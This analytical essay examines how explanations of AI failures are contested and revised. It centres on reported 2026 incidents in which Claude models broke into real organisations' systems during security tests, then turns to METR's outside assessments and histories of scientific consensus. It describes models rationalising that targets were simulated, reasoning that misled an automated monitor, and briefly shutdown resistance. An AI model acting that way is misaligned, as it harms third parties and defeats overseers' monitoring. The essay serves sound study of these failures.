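In 2026 Anthropic changed its explanation of a serious failure within six weeks. On 30 July, it disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left it connected.

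Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning, so the company inferred that Claude had believed it was attacking simulated targets. Anthropic also sent Congress a letter blaming the misconfiguration, but later walked this back. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei has accepted that this "could have been handled better". Some outsiders also emphasised the test environment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar drew the same lessons from the incidents as from an earlier OpenAI case that he had called mainly a containment story.

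By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had blamed both poor operational security and the models' behaviour. The full analysis followed on 9 September in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident. It describes two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

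The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public repository. To test whether the model had simply been mistaken about where it was, Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence or instructions and showed the original evidence to fresh copies of the model.

| Test of Claude Mythos 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Show fresh copies each piece of evidence by itself | They judged 79% of it to be from real systems, but the model had said so in only about 1% of its steps during the incident |
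| Add signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan | It said the target might be real 88% of the time instead of 11%, but still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time |
| State outright that the system was real | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
| Remind it which systems it was allowed to touch, immediately before it acted | It stopped 90% of the time |
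| Give the same reminder three steps earlier | It stopped 40% of the time |

The second test is the best evidence that Claude's attacks were not an honest mistake. If Claude had attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated, it should have attacked less often when it had more reason to doubt this. Its behavior hardly changed, although what it wrote changed a great deal. Its beliefs still mattered to some extent, because in the third test it gave up its original route once the evidence was unambiguous.

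The first test is less convincing than it appears from the gap between 79% and 1%, because the fresh copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access. A reasonable person who had read it would also be slower to conclude that a system was real. Some of the gap therefore comes from trusting a false statement by the testers, and the test cannot measure how much.

Anthropic acknowledges other limits. The replays could not reproduce the original environment perfectly, and they began partway through the incident, so the model may have been continuing a pattern already in the transcript. Language models classified most of the answers. The researchers trust comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, which is another reason to give the second test more weight.

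The other incidents involved more than one kind of mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model wrongly concluded that it was using a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. In most replays it did not stop, so stopping the first time may have been luck.

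The misconfiguration and the misalignment both contributed. Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the test environment had been isolated as intended. But the misconfiguration explains only how the models reached real systems, not why they carried on once there. In a simulated version of one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The setup was the same for all three, so the difference must come from the models.

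On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. These testers had connected the model to the internet deliberately, so the misbehaviour did not depend on a misconfiguration, although both sets of tests ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training. It found milder forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 3% of the training attempts it examined, but they did not become more common as training went on. It also compared two versions of Mythos 5 that shared the first part of their training. One then received more exercises in respecting boundaries than the other, which was the released model. The version with more exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and the released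 model averaged 4.1. This comparison is good evidence that the exercises reduce the behaviour, but it does not show where the behaviour came from. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training.

### What outsiders could check about the break-ins

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check whether the model dismissed evidence in the way the company describes. But outsiders cannot compare the two versions from training or examine the model's internal activity during the incident. They also cannot repeat the search for other incidents, which eventually covered about 481 million transcripts. The larger search mattered because the first, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed the fourth incident.

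The transcript also shows the danger of relying on a model's own account. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the incident, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Anthropic's July explanation had relied on the same reasoning.

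Anthropic notified the affected organisations, but none of them appears to have published its own account. The organisations' records could confirm what the models did and when, but would be less useful for working out why, since that depends on what the models had seen and how they responded to it.

The revised explanation makes Anthropic's models look worse than the first one did, which would normally make it more credible. But Anthropic also cites the incidents as a reason to slow down AI development, so a more alarming explanation is not entirely against its interests. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, from November 2026, describes a recurring pattern in which someone reports frightening behaviour by AI agents and others soon blame poor programming or security. The article finds little evidence that the agents in these cases acted of their own volition.

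Some of this dispute is about what words mean. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, so a critic who reserves "misaligned" for models with hidden goals could accept all its experimental results but still reject its conclusion. Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### Assessors with access to company records

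A company can also show its records to outside assessors without publishing them. Anthropic has agreed to let the evaluation group METR investigate the break-ins independently, with access to other transcripts and to staff. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and both sides can extend it.

METR's earlier reviews show why a second reader is useful. In May, METR (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

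In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They found the evidence about safeguards and alignment much less convincing.

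The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public version could have reasoned just as carefully and still been too optimistic about the monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues could report that the omission mattered, but the public still could not judge the examples.

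METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Readers have to take even more of this study on trust, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers move faster and so increase the risks that worried METR.

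That argument may be right, but the redactions made it harder to resolve a disagreement that arose soon afterwards. METR had concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. OpenAI then published richer data about its own models and found only a small increase on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the two companies really differ or the researchers interpreted similar evidence differently.

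Since October, Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced that outside assessors will work inside their companies. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* recounts that Reuters had reported both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The terms they announced give assessors more freedom than some earlier reviews did. OpenAI set out its terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

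| Arrangement | What assessors can see | What the company can do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal report only | Veto or redact it, though Anthropic did neither |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews with staff | Redact any non-public information |
| Six METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Redact narrow categories, but not veto publication |
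| Four organisations embedded at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

The embedded METR staff can say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified, provided they do not reveal what it covered. This should discourage Anthropic from redacting something just because it is embarrassing. But it does not let anyone else test an explanation, and Anthropic can end the arrangement, which no law requires. Mother Jones reports that METR takes no money from AI companies, but also that Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of the study of research speed during the project. The co-author declined, and METR's updated rules now require anyone in that position to withdraw from the work.

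Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Auditors usually check whether a company has met an agreed standard, but here capable assessors could examine the same records and disagree. If they have to keep the evidence confidential, other researchers cannot help them work out who is right.

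To reduce the effect of secrecy, a company could have two groups investigate the same failure separately. OpenAI has enough assessors to do this, provided their agreed scopes overlap. Each group could record its explanation before seeing the other's and say which experiment would change its mind. If the company then ran those experiments and let both groups publish the results, outsiders would learn more than they could from a single trusted opinion, even if most of the records stayed private.

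## What the history of science says about fast agreement and reversal

Few disputes about the causes of AI failures have ended, so there is little evidence of how they usually end. Sociologists and historians have studied longer disputes over cigarettes, gravitational waves and the first neural networks, and have proposed several theories of how scientists reach agreement and why they sometimes abandon it.

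### Measuring agreement from citations

*The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, by Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman, introduced a method that assumes scientists in a dispute form camps that mostly cite their own side, and that these camps merge as the scientists come to agree. *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015) describes the steps. Researchers search a database for papers on a question and connect each paper to the ones it cites. An algorithm then looks for groups of papers that mostly cite one another, and a score called modularity measures how separate the groups are.

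Modularity compares the citations inside each camp with the number expected by chance. Suppose there are $m$ citations in total, of which $L_c$ connect two papers in camp $c$. Let $d_c$ be the number of connections that the camp's papers have, counting citations both made and received. Then

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

The first term is the share of all citations that stay inside the camp. The second is the share that would stay inside if each paper's connections were reassigned at random without changing their number.

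Take two camps of three papers each. Every paper is connected to the other two in its camp, which makes three citations per camp, and one more citation crosses between the camps. There are seven citations in all, and each camp has seven connections, because an internal citation counts once for each of its two papers. The modularity is

$$2 \times \left[\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.36.$$

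If three more citations cross between the camps, it falls to $2 \times [3/10 - (10/20)^2] = 0.10$.

Modularity tends to rise as a network grows, even when researchers disagree no more than before. Shwed and Bearman therefore divide the modularity score by the logarithm of the number of papers. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.13 in a network of 100 papers and 0.065 in a network of 10,000. They repeat the calculation for successive periods and treat a score that falls and then stays low as a sign of consensus.

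adams and Light applied the method to 19,430 papers found in a search for research on how the children of same-sex couples fare, a question then before the US Supreme Court. Modularity was high until the mid-1980s, dropped sharply over the next decade and stayed low. The score cannot reveal what the researchers had agreed on, so adams and Light read the most cited papers, which mostly found no differences from other children. They also repeated the analysis on smaller sets of papers, chosen for their closeness to a core of directly relevant work. The closer they stayed to that core, the later the agreement seemed to arrive. Even with thousands of papers, the date of a consensus depends on which papers researchers count.

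Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, describe three paths that a literature can take.

| Path | What researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral | Settle a question quickly and move on to new ones that the answer raises | Climate change |
| Cyclical | Keep returning to the same question | Smoking, in the 1950s |
| Flat | Keep answering outside critics whose objections have little scientific relevance | Autism and vaccines |

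They wrote that article in reply to Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), who had objected in *Detecting communities through network data* that a citation can express disagreement. When these critics treated 5% or 10% of citations as negative, the algorithm sorted the papers into noticeably different groups. They also argued that the groups are usually specialties. Researchers who study lung cancer and those who study breast cancer may seldom cite each other even if they don't disagree about anything.

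Shwed and Bearman answered that the critics had misunderstood the role of groups in their method. They added that only an expert can tell a hostile citation from a friendly one, and that the purpose of their method was to avoid expert judgement. That is a good reason to leave the citations unsorted, but it does not show that a low score means agreement. *Assessing the role of negative citations in science* (2015) reports that as many as one in 50 citations in a leading immunology journal were critical, fewer than the critics assumed. However, widely read papers were criticised more often, and a field in open dispute may have more critical citations.

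The worry about specialisms has some independent support. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* tracked a related network of HIV research papers, linked by shared references. The network's modularity generally rose between 1988 and 2008, but it dropped sharply around 1999, after the journals began labelling articles by discipline, a change that is unlikely to have settled any scientific question.

If the method works for AI failures, modularity should fall as researchers settle on a cause. But nearly everyone who writes about adversarial examples cites the same first report and the same standard tests, so a low score might only reflect agreement on how to measure the failure. The method would also count Nakkiran's reply to Ilyas and colleagues as a sign of agreement, even where it disagrees with them. For glitch tokens, the method could miss real agreement, because people settled on the explanation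 largely on a forum, outside the usual citation databases. A very small literature is what adams and Light call the most basic form of "no consensus", which would be wrong here.

### Agreement as a by-product of discovery

The sociologist Randall Collins argued in 1994 that natural scientists agree so readily because they discover things so quickly. As Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016) summarise his argument in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, new technology keeps revealing new phenomena, and scientists earn more credit for reporting one than for contesting an old result. They therefore stop arguing about old results, which frees them to make discoveries even faster. The historian Thomas Kuhn had treated rapid discovery as a result of consensus, while Collins thought that each encourages the other.

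To measure both, Evans and colleagues took the titles and abstracts of about 168,000 papers published from 1991 to 2011 in eight disciplines. They assumed that a discipline with more consensus concentrates its language on fewer words. If $p_w$ is the share of all the text made up by word $w$, and $V$ is the number of different words, their consensus score is

$$1 - \frac{-\sum_w p_w \log p_w}{\log V}.$$

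A discipline that used four words equally often would score 0. If one word made up 70% of its text and the other three 10% each, it would score about 0.32. The researchers measured the speed of discovery by how much the discipline's vocabulary changed from each three-year period to the next.

The natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences on both measures, and disciplines with more consensus also tended to show more rapid discovery. Contrary to the expected ranking, vocabulary changed faster in chemistry and biology than in physics, and more slowly in economics than in sociology. A correlation across eight disciplines is modest evidence, and it cannot show whether Kuhn or Collins was right about which comes first, consensus or rapid discovery.

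Concentrated language is also a doubtful sign of agreement. The papers on model collapse constantly use that term but define it in eight ways, so measuring agreement by shared vocabulary would count this as consensus.

Collins's theory predicts that AI researchers will accept explanations early and leave them unchecked while pursuing newer results. The texture explanation fits this prediction, since other work took it as a premise within a year or so. Adversarial examples are an exception, because researchers have rapidly produced new attacks and defences for over a decade without agreeing on a cause.

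Physics may differ from research on AI failures in that building on a result often tests it. An instrument designed around a false theory will probably fail. Adversarial training works whichever theory a developer believes, so progress of this kind does little to show which theories are wrong.

### When the test is in dispute too

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that two large aluminium cylinders had detected gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Either there were no waves strong enough to detect, or the new detectors were worse than Weber's. To know whether a detector worked, physicists had to know whether it should be finding waves, which was what they had built the detectors to learn.

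Harry Collins, another sociologist, called this circle the experimenter's regress. It arises only when people disagree about what a successful experiment would find. He had also studied physicists trying to build a new type of laser. Written instructions were not enough, and those who succeeded had learned from someone who had already built one. But nobody had to argue about whether a finished laser worked, because a working one could burn a target.

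Calibration can help settle a dispute over whether a detector works. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their gravitational-wave detectors to show that the detectors could pick them up. Weber objected that real gravitational waves might produce a different kind of pulse. By the mid-1970s most physicists had rejected Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, but Collins argued that the experiments alone had not forced them to.

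The philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed, pointing to specific mistakes. For instance, Weber had reported that his detector and another laboratory's responded at the same moments, but because of a mix-up over time zones, the recordings were about four hours apart. Franklin's argument is stronger, since anyone could recognise that mistake without first deciding whether gravitational waves exist. Physicists eventually detected the waves in 2015, with far more sensitive instruments.

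Collins's theory predicts that disputes over AI failures will last a long time when the rival explanations imply different standards for a fair test. The argument over shutdown resistance closely fits this prediction. People who think the models were confused can say that any prompt that leaves some resistance is unclear. If a prompt removes all resistance, people who think the models disregarded their instructions can say it was too forceful to reveal that habit.

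Researchers could calibrate these tests by fine-tuning a model to avoid shutdown as an end in itself, then checking whether each test detects that drive. Weber's objection would apply here too, because a drive that researchers trained into a model might look different from one that arose by accident.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to skill. Weber's rivals had to build their own detectors, and much of the necessary knowledge was hard to write down. AI researchers can exchange exact prompts and code, and for open-weight models they can study the same system. The BlueDot participant reproduced both sides' results on shutdown in a week. The remaining dispute is about the design of the experiment, which is much easier to examine and change than an experimenter's competence.

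### Communities that agree too soon

In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman suggested that scientists might reach the truth more reliably if they talked to each other less. He used a simple model, which *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) illustrates with doctors choosing between two drugs.

Every doctor knows that drug A works half the time. Drug B is new, and its success rate is either $0.5 + e$ or $0.5 - e$. In fact it is the better drug, but the doctors do not know this. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in B. In every round, those who are more than 50% confident give B to $n$ patients, while the others give A. They all then update their confidence using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. If B succeeds with $k$ of $n$ patients, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds that B is better by

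$$\left(\frac{0.5 + e}{0.5 - e}\right)^{2k-n}.$$

Zollman used $e = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, which makes the two drugs very hard to tell apart. Suppose B succeeds with only 480 of 1,000 patients. This result multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.85, so a doctor who was 53% confident in B is now 49% confident and switches back to A. A result at least this bad happens about 10% of the time.

If all the doctors hear from each other, the same run of bad luck can turn them all against treatment B. Nobody then collects any more data on B, so they never discover the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two neighbours in a ring, a few will probably keep using B long enough to persuade the others. In Zollman's simulations, well-connected communities agreed faster but were more often wrong.

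Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with a wider range of settings and found that the ring's advantage often disappeared. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each per round, the advantage was less than two percentage points when B worked 51% of the time, and zero when B worked at least 52.5% of the time. Larger communities also gained little from being less connected. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected community was right in 99.12% of simulations and took 20 rounds on average. The ring was always right but took 1,977 rounds.

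Limited communication therefore helps only when a question is hard because the theories make similar predictions, the samples are small or few people are working on it. On easier questions, it wastes time. In a later model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, well-connected communities do better if their members sometimes test the option they think is worse, though Rosenstock and colleagues found that this advantage also shrinks when the better option is easier to identify. Zollman (2025) calls the relationship between a network's structure and its members' beliefs "quite complex".

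The model predicts that quick agreement about AI failures is safest when the effect is large. Glitch tokens had such a large effect that a few unlucky trials could hardly have misled a whole forum. Quick agreement would be riskier for a rare behaviour, such as shutdown resistance in 2% of trials, if everyone relied on the same small experiment.

Close contact can mislead people even when they have plenty of data. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that as scientists share more data, methods and collaborators, their agreement adds less to what they can be certain of. A standard formula from statistics shows how large this effect can be. If $N$ teams make errors with an average correlation of $r$, their combined result is as reliable as that of

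$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

independent teams. Ten teams whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones. Teams that study emergent misalignment with the same eight questions and the same language model as judge could easily have correlated errors.

Zollman's model also leaves out commercial secrecy. Its doctors always report their results honestly to the colleagues they are connected to, and in the ring even distant results can eventually influence everyone. A company, by contrast, may never release an awkward result.

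The economist Paul David's *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure* models how a research community settles a question. In the model, whether the community can settle it depends critically on how far its members follow norms of cooperation and disclosure, and the answer they settle on depends partly on the order of events. Secrecy could therefore delay agreement without making it more accurate.

### How often accepted practices fail

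Medicine has the best figures on how often specialists abandon something they had accepted. A 2013 review by Vinay Prasad and colleagues covered ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 1,344 articles that tested a medical practice, 363 tested one that doctors already used.

| Result for the established practice | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed (no better than what it had replaced, or worse) | 146 | 40% |
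| Reaffirmed | 138 | 38% |
| Inconclusive | 79 | 22% |

The 40% figure covers only practices that someone thought worth retesting and whose test the journal published, so it is not the share of all medical practices that are wrong. Researchers seldom run an expensive trial of something nobody doubts, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results.

Hormone treatment after menopause shows how a reversal can happen. In earlier studies, women who chose to take hormones had less heart disease than those who didn't, and there were plausible biological reasons why hormones might protect them. Many doctors prescribed hormones partly to prevent heart disease. In 2002, a large trial that randomly assigned women to hormones or a placebo reported no such protection. The women who chose hormones in the earlier studies tended to be healthier and wealthier to begin with, which confounded the comparison.

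By analogy, an explanation of an AI failure that rests on a correlation and a plausible story is at high risk of being reversed. The belief that RLHF had made text-davinci-002 repetitive was one such explanation, and it proved wrong as soon as someone checked its premise. The explanation of glitch tokens had stronger support and has lasted.

However, the doctors reversed decisions about treatment, not explanations. The two differ because a drug can work for reasons that nobody understands, and a correct theory can suggest a drug that fails. Medicine also has an accepted way to settle questions about treatment, the randomised trial. The closest equivalent for AI failures is to retrain a model with and without the supposed cause, which outsiders usually cannot afford to do with a leading model.

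In a 2022 book on what he calls future-proof science, the philosopher Peter Vickers asks which scientific claims are safe from reversal. He proposes that a claim will almost certainly last if at least 95% of the relevant experts would call it an established fact, and if those experts form a large, international and diverse community. Size and diversity matter because the members of a small group with similar training could all make the same mistake. Vickers argues that the famous overturned views in the history of science, such as the rejection of continental drift, did not meet this standard before they were reversed.

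Probably no explanation in the AI cases meets it either. The under-training account of glitch tokens may well have the support of 95% of the people who have studied them, but that group is small and nobody has surveyed it. The account could still be correct, because the criteria are meant to identify safe claims, and a claim may fail them only because its field is small. The criteria therefore help little in choosing between two recent explanations, but they are a good reason to be cautious about calling either one settled.

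### The perceptron controversy

AI research has had its own famous reversal. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify simple patterns. Newspapers reported that such machines might one day walk, talk and be conscious. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured a rival approach based on symbols and logical rules, published a book of theorems about what perceptrons could not do. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and published a history of the controversy in 1996.

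A small example shows the kind of limit they proved. Suppose a single unit receives two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold $t$. We want it to switch on when exactly one input is 1. That requires

$$0 \le t, \qquad w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le t.$$

Adding the second and third conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2t$. Since $t$ is not negative, $2t$ is at least $t$, so $w_1 + w_2 > t$, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights will work, however long the training lasts.

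Minsky and Papert proved much more general results about perceptrons with a layer of fixed detectors, each of which covers part of an image. Such a perceptron can determine whether the number of black pixels is odd or even only if at least one detector covers the whole image. They also proved that if each detector is limited to a fixed number of pixels, the perceptron can't determine whether a figure is all in one piece once the image is large enough.

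Adding another layer of units solves the small example. One unit switches on when at least one input is 1, another when both are, and a third when the first is on and the second is off. Researchers already knew this in 1969, but they had no good method for training the earlier layers. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending their study to more layers would be "sterile", but they presented this as an intuitive judgement.

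Many people nonetheless thought the book had shown that neural networks in general were a dead end. Olazaran calls the story that the proofs ended neural network research the field's "official history" and argues that it leaves a lot out. The proofs gave people a respectable reason to abandon work that was already in trouble. Minsky and Papert's criticisms had circulated for years before the book appeared, money and talent were already moving to the symbolic approach, and researchers had made little progress in training networks with several layers.

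Researchers questioned the conclusion again in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, which traces errors backwards through a network and adjusts the weights in every layer, could train the networks that had seemed untrainable. Paul Werbos, in 1974, and others had already described versions of the method but attracted little attention. Faster computers and disappointment with symbolic AI also helped revive interest in neural networks. Minsky and Papert reissued their book in 1988 and argued that success on small problems might not carry over to large ones. Developers now train language models with backpropagation.

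Nobody refuted the theorems. The reversal affected only the broader claim, which had lasted about 17 years without a proof. Something similar has happened on a smaller scale with AI failures. Geirhos and colleagues blamed texture bias on the training images, but others repeated the claim as if the bias were inherent to CNNs. Popular accounts of model collapse left out the condition that developers discard their real data.

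If the perceptron case is typical, researchers will keep accepting such claims until a new technique makes the neglected alternative easy to test. For adversarial examples, that technique might be a way to control superposition in a full-sized network.

This comparison is limited in two ways. Minsky and Papert's readers were deciding whether a whole line of research deserved funding, and once the funding had gone, few people were left to prove them wrong. An explanation of a single failure seldom has that effect, and many researchers can now test one cheaply on an open-weight model. The perceptron case is also famous because the conclusion was wrong, and historians have much less reason to write about lines of research that people abandoned quickly and rightly. The case therefore shows how a reversal can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often to expect one.
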